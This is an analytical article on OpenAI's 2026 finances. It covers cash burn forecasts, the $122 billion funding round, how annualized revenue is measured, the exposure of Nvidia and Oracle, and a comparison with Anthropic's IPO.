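OpenAI burned $8 billion in 2025 and forecast in February that it would burn $25 billion in 2026, according to 杨's *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. It burned only $3.7 billion in the first quarter, well under the forecast's average of $6 billion a quarter. Converge Digest reported that OpenAI's revenue was $2 billion a month by the end of March.

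It also closed its $122 billion funding round that month, but much of the money had yet to arrive.

| Investor | Amount | When OpenAI gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $50 billion | $15 billion at first, $35 billion if OpenAI meets certain conditions |
| Nvidia | $30 billion | in three installments |
| SoftBank | $30 billion | in three installments |
| Others (calculated) | $12 billion | presumably at closing |

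Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) describes the installments, whose terms were still under negotiation in February. If the installments were equal, OpenAI got about $47 billion at the start and could count on $40 billion more, but the last $35 billion was uncertain.

OpenAI announced that Amazon would pay the $35 billion "in the coming months when certain conditions are met". According to Reuters, the trigger might be an IPO or artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI can match people at a wide range of tasks. GeekWire found that Amazon's securities filing omits the milestone and the events that would release Amazon from paying. Outsiders therefore can't judge how likely OpenAI was to get the money.

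Even $47 billion would have covered nearly two years of OpenAI's forecast cash burn, not counting whatever cash it already had. OpenAI also had an unused credit line of about $4.7 billion.

OpenAI's funding was less certain when it turned down the Texas expansion, several weeks before March 6 by Gardizy's account. It didn't announce the first $110 billion of the round until February 27. In late January its talks with Nvidia had gone "on ice," and some people at Nvidia doubted OpenAI's business model, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). OpenAI may have made the Texas decision without knowing how much it would raise, but it paused Stargate UK nine days after the round closed.

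OpenAI was in no danger of running out of cash in 2026, but it had missed several monthly revenue targets. That spring, its directors and its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, were worried about data center contracts whose bills would mostly fall due after 2026. In May OpenAI projected that it would burn about $305 billion from 2026 to 2030, Stan reported. Even if all $122 billion arrived, it would have to find more than $180 billion elsewhere, so Friar had good reason to worry about new contracts.

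### Faster spending and flat revenue

By December OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had forecast in February, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Subtracting the first quarter's burn leaves about $41 billion for the other three, or nearly $14 billion a quarter. 杨 attributes the increase mainly to compute contracts and hardware, including OpenAI's own Jalapeno chip and a consumer device.

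OpenAI also raised its forecast of 2026 revenue by about 16%, to $35 billion. With about $5 billion more revenue than planned and $20 billion more cash burn, its spending was roughly $25 billion higher than it had intended in February.

In the third quarter OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion, according to a Financial Times report that Dina (2026) summarized in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It had $2.35 of costs for each dollar of sales. (An operating loss isn't the same as cash burn. OpenAI's figure includes pay in the form of shares, which costs no cash, while a deposit on equipment uses cash long before the full cost appears in the accounts.)

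Sales then stalled. Forlini reported that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly 20% below what OpenAI had expected internally. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026) cites an October report that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion or more by the end of the year. Steady growth from $50 billion in September to $70 billion in December would have put annualized revenue at nearly $63 billion by the end of November. The actual $50 billion was 20% below that, which is consistent with the gap Forlini reported.

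The stall barely affects the 2026 forecast. If annualized revenue stays at $50 billion, OpenAI will take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, close to the $13 billion or so it has told investors to expect. The stall makes the 2027 forecast of $105 billion harder to meet. OpenAI could meet it by growing about 6.5% a month if it started the year at $70 billion in annualized revenue, but from $50 billion it would have to grow nearly 12% every month and end the year at an annualized $190 billion or so. It grew faster than that last summer, but only for a few months.

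According to 虎嗅网, Greg Brockman told staff in early December that until the IPO, OpenAI's most important measure would be "time-discounted revenue" instead of the number of users. This meant employees should prioritize whatever would bring in more money soon. The day before, OpenAI had announced its 100 millionth paying ChatGPT user.

### Leaked figures and annualized revenue

OpenAI is still a private company and doesn't publish full accounts. Most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from leaks.

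| Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| $122 billion raised at a valuation of $852 billion | OpenAI's announcement |
| $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter | Friar's remarks in November |
| $278 billion of burn from 2026 to 2030 | a July presentation, reported by the Financial Times |
| Annualized revenue near $50 billion in September | documents for investors, reported by the Financial Times |
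| Annualized revenue still near $50 billion in November | unnamed people, via the Wall Street Journal |
| $45 billion of burn in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027 | unnamed people, via The Information |
| $130 billion on the balance sheet | one unnamed person, via Fortune |

The leaks mostly agree, but several probably come from the same investor documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had separate sources. Many of the people who see those documents are also deciding what to pay for OpenAI's shares, and some would benefit from a lower price.

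Annualized revenue is the easiest of these figures to misread, because it extends the rate of sales at one moment over a full year. OpenAI's $50 billion at the end of September was five times its revenue for the whole quarter. With steady sales it would have been four times, but sales grew sharply between July and September.

Annualized revenue also depends on the period a company chooses to multiply. Friar said in December that OpenAI's advertising business had grown from $2 billion to $3 billion a year in less than a month. According to 虎嗅网, OpenAI got the $3 billion by multiplying its sales on Cyber Monday, one of the biggest online shopping days of the year, by 365. It had sold about $8 million of advertisements that day.

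OpenAI declined to tell Fortune how it calculates the $50 billion figure for the whole company. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, describes it as a mix of money from current subscriptions and a yearly projection of how much customers will use OpenAI's products. If that is right, part of the $50 billion is a forecast.

In September, news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion, and two weeks later the Financial Times reported $50 billion. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) calls this a "plummet," which is misleading because OpenAI hadn't lost any sales. Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explains that the $70 billion figure, which OpenAI had given investors, included the cloud companies' share of cloud sales, as Anthropic's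 figures do.

The $70 billion still seems unlikely to be a fair comparison. Consumers bring in about half of OpenAI's revenue, and few of them buy through a cloud company. That leaves roughly $25 billion from businesses. If cloud partners kept another $20 billion, they received 44% of the roughly $45 billion that OpenAI's business customers paid in total. Either the partners keep a very large share of the sales they handle, or OpenAI counted sales too broadly.

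### Why burn can fall while spending rises

Between May and July, OpenAI's projected cash burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion to $278 billion. But its total for compute spending was much higher in the July presentation than in February. Stan explains that spending can rise while burn falls because partners finance much of the construction.

Renting data centers from partners delays OpenAI's costs but doesn't reduce them over a long lease. The partner borrows the roughly $44 billion that a gigawatt of capacity costs to build, and OpenAI pays nothing until the site opens. But at $13 billion a year, OpenAI will have paid more in rent after four years than the site cost to build.

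OpenAI would have to pay most of the rent from sales. The July presentation forecasts revenue of $350 billion in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026. Total revenue over the five years would be $750 billion to $900 billion, depending on how early the growth comes. Adding the $278 billion of burn gives total spending of over $1 trillion. Customers would pay for about three-quarters of that, and investors and lenders for the rest.

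The forecasts for 2027 show how much OpenAI's ability to pay for its plans depends on sales. The first two columns below are OpenAI's own forecasts. The other two assume that it spends as planned but sells less.

| $ billion | 2026 | 2027, as forecast | 2027, if revenue doubles | 2027, if revenue stays at $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 35 | 105 | 70 | 50 |
| Cash burn | 45 | 40 | 75 | 95 |
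| Total spending (calculated) | 80 | 145 | 145 | 145 |

On OpenAI's forecast, burn falls by $5 billion even though spending rises by $65 billion. But if revenue merely doubles, which would be excellent growth for almost any other company, burn rises to $75 billion. (The last two columns are somewhat too gloomy. OpenAI would need fewer chips to serve fewer customers, and it could train fewer models. It couldn't easily escape its leases.)

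The drop of $27 billion between May and July may therefore mean only that OpenAI had become more optimistic about sales. In February it had forecast a little over $280 billion of revenue for 2030, some $70 billion less than in July. Nobody has published the compute total that went with the May projection, so it isn't clear whether planned spending rose between May and July. The July figure is probably also out of date, because OpenAI has sharply raised its burn for 2026 since February, and some of that increase may have come after July.

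### How long the money would last

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Fortune that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet. At $45 billion a year, that would last 2.9 years, until about the fall of 2029.

That assumes OpenAI can spend all of it, but a balance sheet can include things other than cash. 杨 reports cash reserves of more than $100 billion at the end of September, which may be the same money described more cautiously. Even $100 billion is hard to account for with the March round alone, since the unconditional part came to $87 billion and OpenAI had probably burned around $30 billion by September. The rest must have come from elsewhere, such as older savings, or Amazon's $35 billion if OpenAI had already met the conditions.

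| Yearly burn | $100 billion lasts | $130 billion lasts |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion (forecast for 2027) | 2.5 years | 3.3 years |
| $45 billion (forecast for 2026) | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |
| $75 billion (if revenue only doubles in 2027) | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| $95 billion (if revenue stays at $50 billion) | 1.1 years | 1.4 years |

Under OpenAI's own plan, the money would run out a little sooner than in the simple calculation. Subtracting $45 billion for 2026 and $40 billion for 2027 from the July total of $278 billion leaves $193 billion for the following three years, or $64 billion a year. At that rate, $130 billion would run out in the first half of 2029, and OpenAI would need about another $100 billion to reach the end of 2030. If the extra burn in 2026 comes on top of the July total, that need would rise to nearly $125 billion.

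OpenAI can pay its bills for about the next two years even if it raises no money and sales fall moderately short of expectations, but to pay for the whole plan it needs both rapid growth and a very large amount of new money.

### Nvidia's smaller promises

Some of the risk has moved to OpenAI's suppliers, and Nvidia has twice promised less than it first discussed.

In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed each gigawatt of a planned 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In December Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said there was still no definitive agreement. In February 2026 Nvidia invested $30 billion instead. According to Tech Times, Jensen Huang gave OpenAI's coming IPO as one reason for the smaller sum and expected this to be Nvidia's last investment before the listing.

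The smaller deal was better for OpenAI in one way, because the $30 billion didn't depend on building anything. Under the original plan, the first gigawatt was due in the second half of 2026, so if payments were an even $10 billion per gigawatt, OpenAI would have received at most about $10 billion by the end of that year. But it lost money it might have received around 2028 or later, when its plans become most expensive.

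The guarantee for the Ohio campus also shrank. OpenAI has no investment-grade credit rating, so lenders wanted to rely on Nvidia's. In late July the Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion, and Nvidia's shares fell 5%. Three weeks later the proposal was for less than $120 billion, according to Dina's *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (2026). The final limit was $105 billion.

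Nvidia's first proposed guarantee for OpenAI's data center covered 10 gigawatts at $25 billion per gigawatt, and its second covered about 5 gigawatts at up to $24 billion per gigawatt. Nvidia offered almost the same protection per gigawatt for half the campus and put off deciding about the rest. These figures don't strongly support the suggestion in *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center* (Patrizio, 2026) that the cut hinted at a lack of confidence in OpenAI. The Journal reported that Nvidia wanted to calm its own investors, and Alan Howard, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told Patrizio that Nvidia had been "sticking their neck out a bit too far".

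Lenders are also most likely to need Nvidia's guarantee when Nvidia can least afford to pay. OpenAI is most likely to miss its rent if demand for AI falls, which would also reduce Nvidia's chip sales.

Nvidia already had other troubles by early December. 虎嗅网 reports that S&P had put Nvidia's credit rating on watch for a downgrade, and that on December 4 Nvidia disclosed a serious weakness in its financial controls and failed to file its quarterly report on time. Its shares fell about 8% that day. Forlini connects the fall to the report of OpenAI's flat revenue and to a Senate hearing at which Huang had testified, so OpenAI was at most part of the cause.

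### Oracle's exposure

Oracle has more to lose than Nvidia because it is borrowing heavily to supply OpenAI long before it receives most of the rent. Even in December, the average yearly payment under Oracle's contract with OpenAI was more than OpenAI's annualized revenue.

虎嗅网 cited a December 4 Reuters report that the cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default had reached a record as worries about OpenAI's finances grew. Yields on several of Oracle's dollar bonds, the return investors demand for holding them, also reached new highs. Oracle had said earlier that it had all the funding it needed to fulfill the OpenAI contract. That addresses whether Oracle can finish the data centers, but investors are also asking whether OpenAI will pay for them afterward.

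A record insurance cost makes Oracle's next loan more expensive, though it doesn't mean that a default is likely. Oracle would presumably try to recover the difference from its customers. Doubts about OpenAI can therefore raise the price of its compute, even if it never misses a payment.

### The $20 billion round

In September OpenAI set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. When demand fell short, the company lowered the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion. It had secured about $11 billion by November 6 and then gave investors more time. One financial adviser told the Financial Times that none of their wealthy clients was interested, and described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*.

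OpenAI could manage without the missing $9 billion, which would cover only about ten weeks of its cash burn. The shortfall matters more as a sign of how investors will respond when the company asks for $100 billion. OpenAI also plans to borrow, which is expensive for a company with no credit rating from the major agencies.

Landymore reported that investors complained about how little they could see of OpenAI's finances and how fast it was using cash. The revision from $70 billion to $50 billion probably added to their concerns. Even if OpenAI had only changed how it counted, investors had reason to wonder which other figures depended on a choice of method.

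### Anthropic's listing and the case for OpenAI

OpenAI's supporters can point out that much of this is recent. Quarterly revenue grew nearly 50% in the third quarter, and two flat months don't prove that growth is over. The $1.25 trillion valuation is still 47% above March's. Until this fall, OpenAI had usually raised more than it sought. The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026) reports that the Financial Times itself thought it too soon to say that OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry. According to Forlini, OpenAI told reporters that it had barely begun to turn AI's economic potential into sales.

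The market was also poor in general, and one investor told the Financial Times that the "air has come out of the bubble". Investors were worried about AI companies' spending and tighter regulation after the Democrats won the midterm elections.

But Anthropic raised far more in the same market. Its November IPO raised a record $81 billion, and a private share sale at the same time brought the total to nearly $120 billion, 虎嗅网 reports. Anthropic listed at a valuation of $1.5 trillion after early talk of $2 trillion, so investors didn't accept every price, but they were willing to put a great deal of money into an AI company that autumn.

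| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | about $17 billion |
| Operating loss | $13.5 billion | $0.57 billion |
| Costs per dollar of revenue (calculated) | $2.35 | $1.03 |
| Latest valuation | $1.25 trillion, sought from private investors | $1.5 trillion, at its IPO |

An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that the two companies "do not deserve to be within 20 per cent of one another". OpenAI's valuation was 17% below Anthropic's. If OpenAI's cloud sales are counted the way Anthropic counts its own, OpenAI had annualized revenue of $70 billion and was asking for about 18 times that. Anthropic listed at about 18.5 times the $81 billion it had reached in October. OpenAI's investors would therefore be paying about the same for each dollar of sales, at a company that loses much more money and has stopped growing, at least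 for now. On the $50 billion figure, they would be paying 25 times revenue.

(Reports of Anthropic's value since the listing conflict. Dina puts it at $1.4 trillion, citing the Financial Times, while two days later Forlini put the shares 45% above their IPO price, which would make the company worth about $2.2 trillion.)

Anthropic's small loss may not last. As Mills notes, it has signed computing deals that will cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and most of those bills have yet to arrive. In the spring, OpenAI's obligations were much larger than Anthropic's, but the gap is shrinking. As Anthropic takes on these bills, it has nearly $120 billion of new money, and it had positive cash flow of $2.6 billion in the third quarter.

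OpenAI has moved its own IPO to the first half of 2027. The listing could bring in money from the share sale and Amazon's $35 billion, if Amazon hasn't already paid it. OpenAI might need to raise about as much as Anthropic did for the listing alone to cover its plan to 2030.

Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to list at less than $1.25 trillion unless the mood improves quickly. Anyone who believes that has little reason to join the current round, because they could wait a few months, read audited accounts, and buy the same shares for less.
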